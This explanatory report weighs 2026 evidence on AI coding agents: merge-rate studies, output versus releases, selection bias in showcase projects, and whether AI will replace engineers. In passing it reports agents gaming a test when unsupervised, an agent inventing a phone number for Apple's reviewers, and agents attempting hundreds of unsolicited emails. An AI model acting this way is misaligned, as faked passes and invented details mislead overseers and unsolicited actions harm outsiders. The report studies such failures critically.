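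Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can add a line to a pull request naming the model that helped write it. Hua searched public pull requests on GitHub and found 297 developers who had named Fable 5 in its first three days. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 in the same weeks and never named Fable 5. The main outcome was the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days.

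Hua used a method called difference-in-differences, in which the comparison group shows what would have happened anyway. Suppose Fable 5 users merged 94% of their changes while they had the model and 91% during the suspension, a fall of 3 points. If the comparison group's rate fell by 1 point over the same dates, perhaps because of a holiday, the method attributes the other 2 points to losing the model. This is correct only if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. The full model is

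*Y*ᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β₀P0 + β₁P1 + β₃P3 + εᵢₜ

*Y*ᵢₜ is 1 if a change that developer *i* opened on day *t* merged within a week, and 0 if it didn't. αᵢ is the developer's usual merge rate, γₜ is whatever affected everyone that day, and εᵢₜ is random variation. P0, P1 and P3 mark the Fable 5 users' changes before the release, during the first three days and after access returned. Each β is the difference between these users' merge rate in that period and their rate during the suspension, after adjusting for the comparison group. The effect of access is the average of β₁ and β₃.

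Hua estimated this effect at +1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). As a check, β₀ compares two periods in which nobody had Fable 5, so it should be zero. The estimate was −2.6 points (−6.2 to +1.1), which is compatible with zero but shows that the two groups could diverge by more than the effect Hua was trying to measure.

Hua also studied five ordinary upgrades, such as the one from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, and compared each developer's code changes in the week before switching and the week after. The newer models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. Among the 1,208 developers who switched, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Hua concluded that the benchmark gains had not led to more finished work.

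### How far the merge rate could have risen

Before the release, the Fable 5 users merged 92.7% of all their pull requests within a week, and during the suspension they merged 91.8%. If the changes in Hua's main analysis merged at about the same rate, a perfect model used for all of them could have raised the rate by only 8.2 points.

The developers didn't use Fable 5 for everything, either. It appeared in 82% of their changes in the first three days, 1% during the suspension and 27% after access returned. The last figure may be too low, because another third of their changes carried a Claude line that named no model. Until 7 July, subscribers also could use no more than half their weekly allowance on Fable 5. On average, access raised the share of changes naming Fable 5 by 54 percentage points. A perfect model used that much would have raised the merge rate by 0.54 × 8.2, or about 4.4 points.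 Hua's interval extends to 4.3 points, so it rules out a perfect model but allows for one that is only slightly worse.

The benchmark gain implies a smaller effect. Fable 5 failed 20.0% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks and Opus 4.8 failed 30.8%, so Fable 5 had about 35% fewer failures. If it also left 35% fewer changes unmerged, the merge rate would rise by 2.9 points (0.35 × 8.2) for changes made with Fable 5 and by 1.6 points for access to it. Hua's estimates were 2.7 and 1.4 points. The suspension therefore provides no evidence that the benchmark gain failed to carry over, but it doesn't show that the gain did, because both intervals also include zero.

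The upgrades are stronger evidence for Hua's conclusion. Developers who switched had merged 95.0% of their changes in the week before, so their merge rate could rise by at most 5 points. The newer models had between 14% and 51% fewer benchmark failures than the ones they replaced. If unmerged changes fell by the same proportion, the merge rate would rise by 0.7 to 2.6 points, depending on the upgrade. Hua's interval for the actual change ends at +0.2 points, below that range. Subtracting the change among developers who didn't switch gives −1.1 points (−3.1 to +0.9), which still excludes most of the predicted range.

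But that prediction assumes that changes go unmerged because the model wrote bad code. In a sample of 2,019 changes from the suspension study, authors had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. An author may leave a change unmerged because they were trying something out, changed their mind or found a duplicate. A better model would prevent few of these cases, so the room for improvement may be well under 5 points.

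A merge is also weak evidence of quality when developers merge their own changes. The maintainers in METR's study rejected many patches that had passed the tests, but few of the changes in Hua's sample were reviewed by a second person. Hua acknowledges that the estimates are too small if models differ mainly in ways that only another reviewer would notice.

### Outcomes with more room

Hua anticipated the objection about ceilings and looked at other outcomes. Developers merged only about 75% of their changes within an hour, so that rate could have risen a lot. Access to Fable 5 changed it by 0.0 points (−5.8 to +5.8), and the upgrades changed it by +0.8 (−2.1 to +3.8). However, the hour starts when a developer opens the pull request, and the model has usually done most of its work by then. If the old model needed an afternoon of corrections to produce a change and the new one needed ten minutes,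 both changes could still merge within an hour.

Failed checks are a better measure. In the upgrade study, 19% of the changes that went through automatic tests or other checks failed at least one. This share should have fallen if the newer models wrote more reliable code, but it changed by +0.3 percentage points (−1.4 to +2.0), so a drop of more than 1.4 points is unlikely. Developers may have had both models fix most errors before opening the pull request, in which case the better model's advantage would again be that it took less time.

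The number of merged changes per week has no ceiling, and it should rise if a model saves time that developers then spend on more changes. Developers who switched merged 2.4% more per week than those who didn't (−4.9% to +10.2%). This is the most relevant of Hua's results for an employer, but it is too imprecise to show that upgrades make no difference. The Opus line had five upgrades between February and September 2026. If each changed output by the same percentage, the interval would allow a total change between a 22% fall and a 63% rise over all five. Hua also measured only one week on each side of an upgrade, and people may need longer to learn what a new model can do.

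Hua couldn't test weekly output in the same way during the suspension, because the comparison group's output was falling for reasons related to how Hua had sampled it. The Fable 5 users opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards, so losing the model evidently didn't stop them from working. They may have switched to other companies' models, since the share of their changes with any Claude line fell from 16.5% in the first three days to 6.7% during the suspension.

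### What developers delegate

Hua suggests that newer models made little difference because developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. This fits the high merge rates and a survey in which Anthropic's staff said they mainly delegate work that is easy to check. Developers also didn't seem to give the new models harder work. Their descriptions were about as long as before, mentioned about as many files and announced new features about as often, although these are crude measures of difficulty.

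If Hua is right, a firm gets little from a better model until its developers start delegating harder tasks to it. Even then, the merge rate might not rise, since harder changes are less likely to be merged.

Records from before changes are merged suggest that the older models had trouble with some of this work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public projects whose developers had installed a tool that logs their conversations with AI agents. Only 59.4% of the agents' code ended up in commits (saved batches of changes), and developers deleted most of the rest. In sessions with Claude Code, developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of their prompts, according to labels assigned by a language model.

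A developer can discard two-fifths of an agent's code and still merge the change. With a better model, developers might make fewer corrections and discard less code without the merge rate changing. Comparing the share of code that the same developers keep from different models would give a more sensitive measure than the outcome Hua used.

The 59.4% share leaves out sessions in which the developer abandoned everything the agent wrote, because those logs never become public. If such sessions accounted for a fifth of all agent-written code, the true share would be about 48%. Deleted code isn't always wasted, though, because a developer may learn from a failed attempt. The share was 44.3% in the first release of the data, in April 2026, but that release covered a smaller and different set of projects, so the rise isn't good evidence that agents improved.

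There is also some evidence that better models change how much people produce. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed developers who had started using Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The tool's estimated effect on their commits fell and then levelled off while Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, but rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. They also cite a study of Cursor by Sarkar and Melas-Kyriazi, which found that people sent agents 44% more messages per week after Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were released, especially about more complex tasks. This is the opposite of what we would expect from Hua's explanation.

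These results don't directly contradict Hua's estimates, because they concern an earlier upgrade and different outcomes. Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a developer from one year earlier, so anything else that raised coding activity in late 2025, such as improvements to Claude Code itself, would also look like an effect of the new model.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how much of the extra code turns into finished software. They combined the public records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers with Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters today may be using AI privately. They then compared how each person's output changed, up to 30 weeks after adoption.

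The table gives output after adoption as a multiple of what it would have been otherwise. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents edit files under the developer's supervision. The last column also includes agents that work alone on an assigned task. A release is a version of the software packaged for people to use.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All three kinds of tool |
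|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Commits | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Developers using interactive agents wrote more than eight times as much code but made only 20% more releases. For all three kinds of tool combined, the figures are 17 times as much code and 30% more releases. The last column adds up gains from separate groups of adopters, so no single group went through the whole sequence.

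Demirer and colleagues explain this pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing code and deciding what to include. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by *G* and human effort stays the same, their best-fitting version multiplies the next stage's output by

*G*′ = 1 / ∛(0.75/*G*³ + 0.25)

The 0.75 means that a 1% increase at one stage initially raises the next stage's output by 0.75%. The cube comes from an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, so *G* is 3.28 and the formula predicts 54% more files, compared with an actual increase of 51%. Applying the formula four more times gives a 9% increase in releases, close to the actual 10%. Even unlimited code would raise the number of files by only 59%.

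The fit is less impressive than it looks because Demirer and colleagues chose two numbers to match five results. The formula also underestimates the effect of interactive agents, which raised the number of files by 187%. Demirer and colleagues think this is because agents also help at later stages, which would mean that the bottleneck can move as AI improves.

The counts may exaggerate how much of the gain disappears. AI tends to write wordier code, which inflates the number of lines without adding anything useful. A project that releases a new version monthly may keep that schedule while putting twice as much into each version. The release figures also come from a much smaller group, 2,800 of roughly 17,000 Claude Code adopters, because the method only works for developers who had made a release shortly before adopting the tool.

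The percentages are also averages across people, so someone who rarely codes counts as much as someone who codes all day. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. The lower figure is probably closer to what a firm of full-time engineers could expect.

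### Who adopts, and in which weeks

People often start using a tool when they are about to do a lot of work, so their output might have risen without it. To gauge this effect, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Docker adopters' commits settled at 23% above the expected level. Even if that whole increase came from the timing of adoption, it is much smaller than the 109% increase for interactive agents.

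A company's own records show who could have used a tool and didn't. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that developers run by typing commands. They predicted the output of engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 January 2026 from the records of engineers who never used either. Over the next 16 weeks, the adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted (14.5% to 33.7%). These engineers already had an older version of Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is a gain over earlier AI tools.

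When Murphy-Hill and colleagues pretended that the rollout had happened in October 2025, they found no effect (−1.1%, from −10.6% to +8.6%). This suggests that the adopters weren't already pulling ahead, but it can't rule out something else that began in January, such as adopters' teams starting work on a big product.

The Microsoft engineers who adopted Copilot CLI weren't typical of the company. Engineers were more likely to try it if their colleagues or manager used it, and more likely to keep using it if they already produced a lot of pull requests. Those who start in the first week may also have the most to gain, so Microsoft couldn't assume that the remaining engineers would also produce 24% more pull requests.

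Comparing each engineer's weeks with one another controls for stable differences between people. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used a tool on three days than in their own weeks without it, and 50% more when they used it on five or more days. But an engineer who spends a week in meetings has little use for a coding agent and merges little code. If the next week is free for coding, both agent use and merged code will rise even if the agent doesn't help. Murphy-Hill and colleagues therefore treat this result as an association, not an effect of the tools.

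The same uncertainty affects their comparison of the two tools. Among engineers who used only one, pull requests rose by 25% in weeks with Copilot CLI and by 11% in weeks with Claude Code, although Claude Code generally ranked higher in public comparisons for this kind of work at the time. Engineers may have used the tools for different tasks, or Copilot CLI may have suited Microsoft's systems better, since Microsoft owns GitHub. The three researchers also work for Microsoft, which they acknowledge may have influenced the study.

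### Whether more output is worth more

None of these studies measured what the extra software was worth to the people who paid for it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues describe quality as the pressing open question, because merged pull requests may add complexity that slows later work. In the SWE-chat data, an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when an agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, compared with 0.12 when people wrote it all. The people and projects in the two groups differed, so agents may not be responsible for the whole gap. A count of merged changes would not show this difference in security.

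Demirer and colleagues looked for evidence of value in app store data. In Apple's store, the number of new apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months, a rough measure of use, stayed about the same. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Google's stores for Android apps and Chrome extensions showed no increase in total use either.

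The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no more time for apps than they had before. Good apps may also need longer than three months to find an audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. Their data also leave out software that firms build for their own use, where an extra feature can save money without adding any downloads.

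## Demonstrations and how they are selected

A demonstration tests an AI system on a single project, usually much larger than a benchmark task, to find out how far the system can get, whereas records of deployed use cover thousands of people doing ordinary work. In 2026, engineers used AI to write a working C compiler in two weeks and to translate a half-million-line program into another programming language in 11 days. People often cite such projects as evidence that AI can do the work of whole teams.

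A demonstration can support the claim that an AI system can do something at least once, given enough money and help, or the stronger claim that it can do such things regularly. One genuine success proves the weaker claim, no matter how many failures came before it, but not the stronger one. An app store trying to keep out AI-written spam has to take the weaker claim seriously, because spammers can keep trying after many failures. But an employer thinking of replacing engineers needs the stronger claim to be true, because the firm's software has to work every month.

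### Five projects from 2026

Kapoor and colleagues carried out the last project in this table. The costs are for using the AI models and don't include people's time.

| Project | Time | Cost | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler (Anthropic) | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 | A researcher designed the tests and the surrounding software |
| Web browser (Cursor) | One week | $10,000–$50,000 | Setup |
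| vinext, a web development tool (Cloudflare) | About a week | About $1,100 | An engineer worked with the model |
| Port of Bun to Rust (Anthropic) | 11 days | About $165,000 | An engineer monitored the work and corrected the process |
| iPhone app (CRUX) | 45 minutes, then ten days of review | About $1,000 | Eight hours of setup and five interventions |

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler without internet access. It can build the core of the Linux operating system and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But the programs it produces are less efficient than those from GCC, a standard compiler, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. It also relies on GCC for one stage of building Linux for PCs, because the code it produced for that stage was too large. One user reported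 that it couldn't compile "hello world", usually the first program a student writes. Chris Lattner, who built another widely used compiler, reviewed the code for Modular. He compared it to what a strong undergraduate team might produce early in a project, and thought that alone was remarkable.

Hundreds of agents running GPT-5.2 wrote Cursor's browser. It had more than a million lines of code and could display simple websites, but Kapoor and colleagues describe it as far from production quality, and one user who tried to build it got 32 errors. Cloudflare's vinext reimplements Next.js, a popular tool for building websites. The engineer behind vinext reported that it covered 94% of Next.js's programming interface and built sites 4.4 times as fast. Other programmers then found security limitations, and much of what vinext does comes from Vite, an existing tool it is built on.

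The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, has the best evidence of real use. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated 535,000 lines of code from Zig into Rust. The new version passed Bun's whole test suite on every platform, but the team later found and fixed 19 faults that the port had introduced. Prisma, a company that had had trouble with Bun, ran the same script repeatedly on both versions. The old version's memory use reached 900 megabytes by about the 96th repetition and kept growing, while the new version's peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 repetitions. Willison (2026) found the Rust version running inside Anthropic's Claude Code in July and reports that the first stable release of the port followed on 20 August.

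Kapoor and colleagues set up the CRUX project to test AI on long, real tasks. In its first experiment, they asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a simple app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were more interested in how the agent handled the certificates, forms and privacy policy that Apple requires than in the code. The agent submitted a breathing-exercise app after 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. Writing and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest of the money was spent on checking whether Apple had replied.

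Four of the five human interventions in the app project resulted from Apple's rules or a crash in the surrounding software. The fifth came when the agent couldn't find login details that the team had given it. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for one, and the published app has a sound switch that does nothing.

### Which tasks people try

Most of these tasks came with a reference to check the answer against. Carlini had several compiler test suites and could compare the new compiler with GCC. Sumner had the original program and its tests, which made about 1.4 million checks on Linux. The engineer at Cloudflare had Next.js and its tests. With such a reference, agents can work unattended for days, because each failing test gives them something to fix. A firm that wants new software usually has no finished version to compare it with. People planning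 a demonstration also have good reason to pick the tasks on which they expect AI to help most, the kind of tasks that developers in METR's second trial held back.

Agents did much worse on a task without such a reference. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. For each question, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use to do the research and write a paper. The original papers' authors reviewed the results and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, both clear rejections.

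The agents did all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments. However, they relied heavily on small or artificial datasets, and when automated reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The lack of a test suite may not fully explain these failures, since research differs from programming in other ways too. But a firm that had seen only the compiler and Bun would have had little warning of them.

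### Attempts and supervisors

Readers seldom learn how many attempts came before a published success. Carlini is unusually open about this and reports giving the same task to each model in the Claude 4 series. The earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Sumner planned to spend a week testing whether a new model could port Bun, and at first didn't expect it to work. If it had failed, Sumner might never have written about it.

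Retries within a project are less of a problem than projects that somebody abandons and never mentions, because the published figures include the cost of retries but leave out the abandoned projects. Bun's tests went from failing in 972 files to failing in 23 over two days, and the reported $165,000 covers all the work in between.

Developers who test AI systems by submitting AI-written papers to conferences can easily hide failures. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can cheaply generate many papers and announce only the acceptances. One paper by AI Scientist-v2 scored above a workshop's acceptance threshold, and the system's developers disclosed that they had submitted three. Without that number, a reader couldn't tell whether the system succeeds one time in three or one time in fifty.

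The people in charge also had unusual expertise. Sumner wrote the first version of Bun alone, and spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each pattern in the old code. After a trial on three files, Sumner started the full port, and within about two minutes the copies of Claude were undoing each other's work. Sumner changed their instructions and restarted them. Carlini's 16 agents got stuck in a similar way on Linux, because they kept hitting the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini wrote a program that compiled most of Linux with GCC and only some files with the new compiler, so each agent could look for different bugs. An expert who can rescue a project like this is a support factor that many firms lack.

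Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment that gives more direct evidence about supervision. Researchers asked two coding agents to train a small AI model to work like a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed when working alone and submitted solutions that gamed the test. One of them, Claude Code, succeeded when a person guided it, and the model it trained could do calculations that weren't in its training data.

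### What gets published as a success

Many of the published accounts come from companies that benefit from a good result. Anthropic sells Claude, which wrote the compiler and the new version of Bun, and it employs Carlini and Sumner. Both describe faults in the results at length, and Sumner discloses the connection. An OpenAI employee's report on a design tool that GPT-5.3 Codex built in 25 hours is less informative. According to Kapoor and colleagues, it describes how the agent planned and checked its work but doesn't analyse the tool's quality, and no outsider has evaluated the tool. Anyone could test the compiler and the browser, because their makers released the code, and people soon found faults in both.

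The same result can also be a success or a failure depending on the goal. The compiler was impressive as a test of whether agents can work productively for two weeks on a well-specified task. As a product, it was much worse than GCC, which is free. Kapoor and colleagues think people disagreed so sharply about the compiler and the browser partly because neither team had made clear what it was measuring.

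Carlini said he was interested in what models can "just barely achieve" now, as a guide to what they will do reliably later. The compiler supports this weaker claim well, but concluding that AI can replace a compiler team requires the stronger claim.

The Bun port had a clearer goal, to pass every existing test. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), who created Zig, objects that the same tests had missed many bugs in the old version, so they couldn't guarantee that the new one was correct. The 19 faults that got past the tests support this objection. But Kelley also admits having doubted that AI could do the port at all, and says that Sumner succeeded. Because it comes from a critic who knows the code well, this admission is good evidence for the weaker claim that AI could do the port.

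### How unreported attempts weaken the evidence

Suppose an AI system succeeds on either 5% or 50% of large projects, and we want to know which. If somebody announces a single attempt beforehand and it succeeds, that result favours the 50% rate by 10 to 1, because success is ten times as likely at that rate.

Now suppose that the person makes up to 20 attempts, stops at the first success and reports only that. At a 5% success rate, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. At a 50% success rate, it is nearly 100%. The published success therefore favours the higher rate by only about 1.6 to 1. For up to *n* attempts, the ratio is

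(1 − 0.5ⁿ) / (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

The last column gives the probability of the 50% rate for someone who started out thinking the two rates equally likely.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of a success at a 5% rate | Chance of a success at a 50% rate | Ratio | Probability of the 50% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 5 | 23% | 97% | 4.3 to 1 | 81% |
| 20 | 64% | Almost 100% | 1.6 to 1 | 61% |
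| 100 | 99% | Almost 100% | 1.0 to 1 | 50% |

This can happen without anyone being dishonest. If 100 engineers each try one project with a 5% chance of success, and only those who succeed write about it, at least one success story will almost certainly appear. Each engineer who succeeded could truthfully report doing so on the first try.

Disclosing the failures restores the lost information. If the first success came on the second attempt, the evidence favours a 50% success rate over a 5% rate by 5.3 to 1. If it came on the fourth, the ratio is 1.5 to 1, and from the fifth attempt onward the evidence favours the 5% rate. The weaker claim, that the task is possible, holds whichever attempt succeeded.

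A low success rate may still be good enough if a firm can afford to keep trying and can tell when it has succeeded. At a 5% success rate, 60 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. If each attempt costs $20,000, as the compiler did, the average cost of reaching a success is $400,000, compared with $40,000 at a 50% success rate. A thorough test suite lets the firm discard failures cheaply, but without one an expert has to examine every attempt and might accept a bad one.

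Trying again also helps only if failures are partly a matter of luck. Suppose instead that the system always succeeds on 5% of projects and always fails on the rest. Someone who tries 20 different projects still has a 64% chance of getting at least one success to publish. But a firm with one particular project has a 5% chance of success, however many times it tries.

### Ten good sites out of 111

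Hunt Allcott's 2015 paper, *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, measured how much this kind of selection can mislead. Allcott studied an energy-saving programme that sent American households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. The programme was tested in 111 randomized trials covering 8.6 million households. He used detailed household data from the first ten sites to predict the effect at the next 101, and the predictions were substantially too high.

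The early sites differed from the later ones in ways that made the programme work better there. Power companies in more environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt it, and their customers responded more strongly. Companies also started with the households that used the most energy, so the effect fell as they extended the programme to other households. Ten successful trials couldn't correct for this, because the places that ran them had similar advantages.

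Early AI demonstrations probably have similar advantages, because people who know a lot about AI run them on projects they expect to go well. Ten more ports of well-tested programs, each led by the program's original author, would be little evidence of how a port would go at a firm where the code has few tests and its original authors left years ago.

The parallel is weaker in one respect, because Allcott's later sites received essentially the same programme as the early ones, whereas AI models keep improving. A firm that copies a demonstration a year later may have worse tests and a less expert supervisor, but it might do as well or better because it has a much better model. Carlini's experience with successive Claude models suggests how quickly models can become able to do a task.

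Demonstrations also lack a comparison group, which each of Allcott's trials had. Sumner estimates that porting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, but nobody tried. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how human teams expect such rewrites to take nine months and can end up spending more than two years. If a hand port of Bun would have overrun in the same way, Sumner's estimate of the saving is too low. It may instead be too high, because the port still needs work. In a forum thread about Kelley's article, *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, one programmer objects that a traditional rewrite would have produced code in the normal style of Rust. Sumner's team translated the Zig code closely and plans to tidy it up gradually.

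The comparison between the old Bun and the new one is similarly uncertain. On Linux, the program shrank from 88 to 70 megabytes. By Sumner's figures, the initial port saved 6.8 of those 18 megabytes, and most of the rest came from later work on how the program is put together. Kelley argues that the team could have made such improvements in Zig. An outsider can't tell how much better Bun would be if the team had spent the same effort and money on the old code.

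### Failures spread too

People also share AI's most embarrassing mistakes. The compiler's failure on "hello world" was more entertaining to share than its success in building Linux. If a model succeeds on 95% of tasks and 1,000 people each try one, about 50 will have a failure to post. Someone who reads only those posts could conclude that the model rarely works.

Even a failure on a task announced in advance can be weak evidence. In the example of 5% and 50% success rates, one failure favours the lower rate by only 1.9 to 1, because the better system also fails half the time. The failure may also come from an incidental obstacle such as a CAPTCHA.

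Failures also go out of date faster than successes, because a later model can usually do what an earlier one did and may well succeed where the earlier one failed. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent about 80 hours stuck in one part of a Pokémon game that most children finish in about 25 hours. An AI agent that ran a small shop in Anthropic's office at first lost a lot of money through poor planning and excessive discounts. With newer models, the shop made a profit every week, although journalists still talked the agent into giving away its stock.

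The rejected research papers are better evidence than most failures because the selection favoured the agents. Kirgis and colleagues tried several models and chose the one that did best. Their first runs used less reasoning and produced papers too weak to send to the reviewers, so the reviewers judged only the better runs. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own coding software, and found nearly all the same problems. But there were only two research questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which might do better.

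### Single cases as early warnings

Kapoor and colleagues defend long, real-world tests of this kind, which they call open-world evaluations. An evaluator gives an agent one task or a few, lets people help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and studies the record of what the agent did. The aim is to find the most AI can do under favourable conditions, because abilities that are expensive and unreliable today may soon be common. Benchmarks are poorly suited to this because runs this long cost too much.

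The App Store experiment is a good example of such a warning. After the initial setup, each additional app might cost about $25 to write and submit. Even if Apple accepted only 5% of them, a spammer could get one published for an average of $500. Apple would therefore need to prepare long before agents became reliable. Kapoor and colleagues told the company about their results four weeks before publishing them.

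They are frank about the limits of this approach. A success under favourable conditions says little about what a typical attempt would achieve. With only one or two runs per model, luck can matter more than the difference between models, so the results can't rank them. Other researchers can't repeat a run exactly, partly because the internet changes and an agent may later find a solution there. Experts have to judge the results, and the records can be too long for anyone to check completely. When people help, it can also be hard to say how much of the success belongs to the agent. Kapoor and colleagues propose six rules for dealing with these problems:

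| Rule | A case that illustrates it |
|---|---|
| State what the test measures and what would follow from success | People judged the compiler both as a test of endurance and as a product |
| Record when, why and how people step in | Only one of the five interventions in the App Store experiment was the agent's fault |
| Study the agent's logs and publish them | The logs revealed the invented phone number |
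| Monitor the agent while it works | Agents in another project tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails |
| Do practice runs first | Two practice runs exposed faults in the setup for the app |
| Report the cost | Building the app cost $25, and waiting for Apple cost about $975 |

These rules would help readers judge how much a supervisor contributed and what counted as success, but they would reveal less about how the task was chosen and how many attempts were made. None requires evaluators to announce a test in advance or report every run they abandon, although Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting success rates over repeated attempts where possible. The practice runs for the app stopped before submission, so they weren't hidden failures to get it published. But in other projects, an evaluator could easily relabel a failed attempt as practice.

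CRUX reduces this problem by planning regular tests and publishing failures such as the rejected papers. It could go further by naming the task, model, budget and definition of success before each run, and committing to publish the result either way. Even if CRUX could run only one attempt, a success would then favour the 50% success rate in the example over the 5% rate by 10 to 1.

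## Evidence about whole jobs

A demonstration ends when the project works, but a worker's role continues. Suppose customers complain that a firm's payment page is slow. An AI system asked to speed it up either succeeds or fails. An engineer might learn that the firm is about to drop the page, persuade a manager not to change it, and spend the week on something else. If the engineer does change the page and payments fail that night, colleagues will phone the engineer.

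In trials of coding tools, a developer stays in charge, so the trials can't show whether an AI system could do the whole job. The remaining evidence is less direct and includes arguments about what the job consists of, employment figures, the history of radiology, and AI companies' judgements about their own researchers.

### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor, who picture the job as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering, think AI won't replace software engineers. Their argument has four premises:

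1. AI has greatly reduced the time it takes to execute, which means designing and writing the code.
2. People still decide what to build, and they still check the result and answer for it. Both require a deep understanding of the code and the business.
3. More capable AI won't take deciding and delivering away from people.
4. When software gets cheaper, people buy much more of it.

They conclude that AI won't cause mass layoffs of engineers, and that demand for engineers may even grow.

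Developers with AI agents produce many times more code, which is good evidence that AI has sped up execution, but they produce only slightly more releases. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that writing code was never the bottleneck, citing a 2019 paper which found that developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time coding, depending on the study. That range is too wide to settle much. Making coding instant would raise output by at most 10% if coding takes 9% of developers' time, but by up to 156% if it takes 61%.

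Their account of the real bottlenecks comes mostly from what software engineers have written and told them about the work. Engineers know the job best, but they also have a motive to believe that their judgement is hard to replace. Developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI was speeding them up.

### Whether better AI would leave people the same work

The third premise is a prediction, and Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons for it. First, once AI can make a kind of decision, every competitor can use it, so the decision no longer gives a firm an advantage and people move on to harder ones. They expect this to continue indefinitely because software keeps getting more complex. Second, societies can choose to keep people accountable through norms, law and policy, even if AI becomes reliable. They compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who controls a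 machine that does the heavy lifting.

Evidence from 2026 can't confirm this prediction, because it comes from AI that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider too unreliable for people to ship critical code without fully testing and understanding it. If people check the code because AI is unreliable, more reliable AI should reduce the checking. The programmer Simon Willison reports that AI already helps with deciding and verifying too, although the value of the work still depends on how deeply a person understands the problem and the solution.

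Even if people still do the deciding and delivering, a firm may need fewer of them. Suppose ten engineers each spend 30% of their time deciding, 40% executing and 30% delivering. If AI makes execution instant, six engineers can do the same work. If it also halves the time that deciding and delivering take, three can. The firm's demand for software would then have to more than triple to keep all ten busy.

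The argument therefore relies heavily on the fourth premise. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the number of programmers in the United States grew from almost none in 1950 to millions as software became cheaper to produce, and that a modern car contains about a hundred million lines of code. But for most of that history, more software required more people to write it. Past growth is weaker evidence about a period when that may no longer be true.

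### The case for replacement

One argument for expecting AI to replace whole jobs is the speed of recent progress. AI companies may be able to train models to decide what to build, as they trained them to code. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose steeply in about a year, so AI has improved at more than coding. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Expert forecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected slower progress. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18. Anyone who argues that AI won't soon learn to decide what to build and verify work has to explain why this forecast is more reliable than the earlier ones that underestimated progress.

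Accountability may also require fewer people than it seems to. A customer who loses money because of faulty software can hold the firm responsible, whoever wrote the code. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. US regulators let it operate without a doctor reading the image. Its maker promises to compensate clinics for harm from the program's mistakes, so the company is accountable even for results that no person has reviewed.

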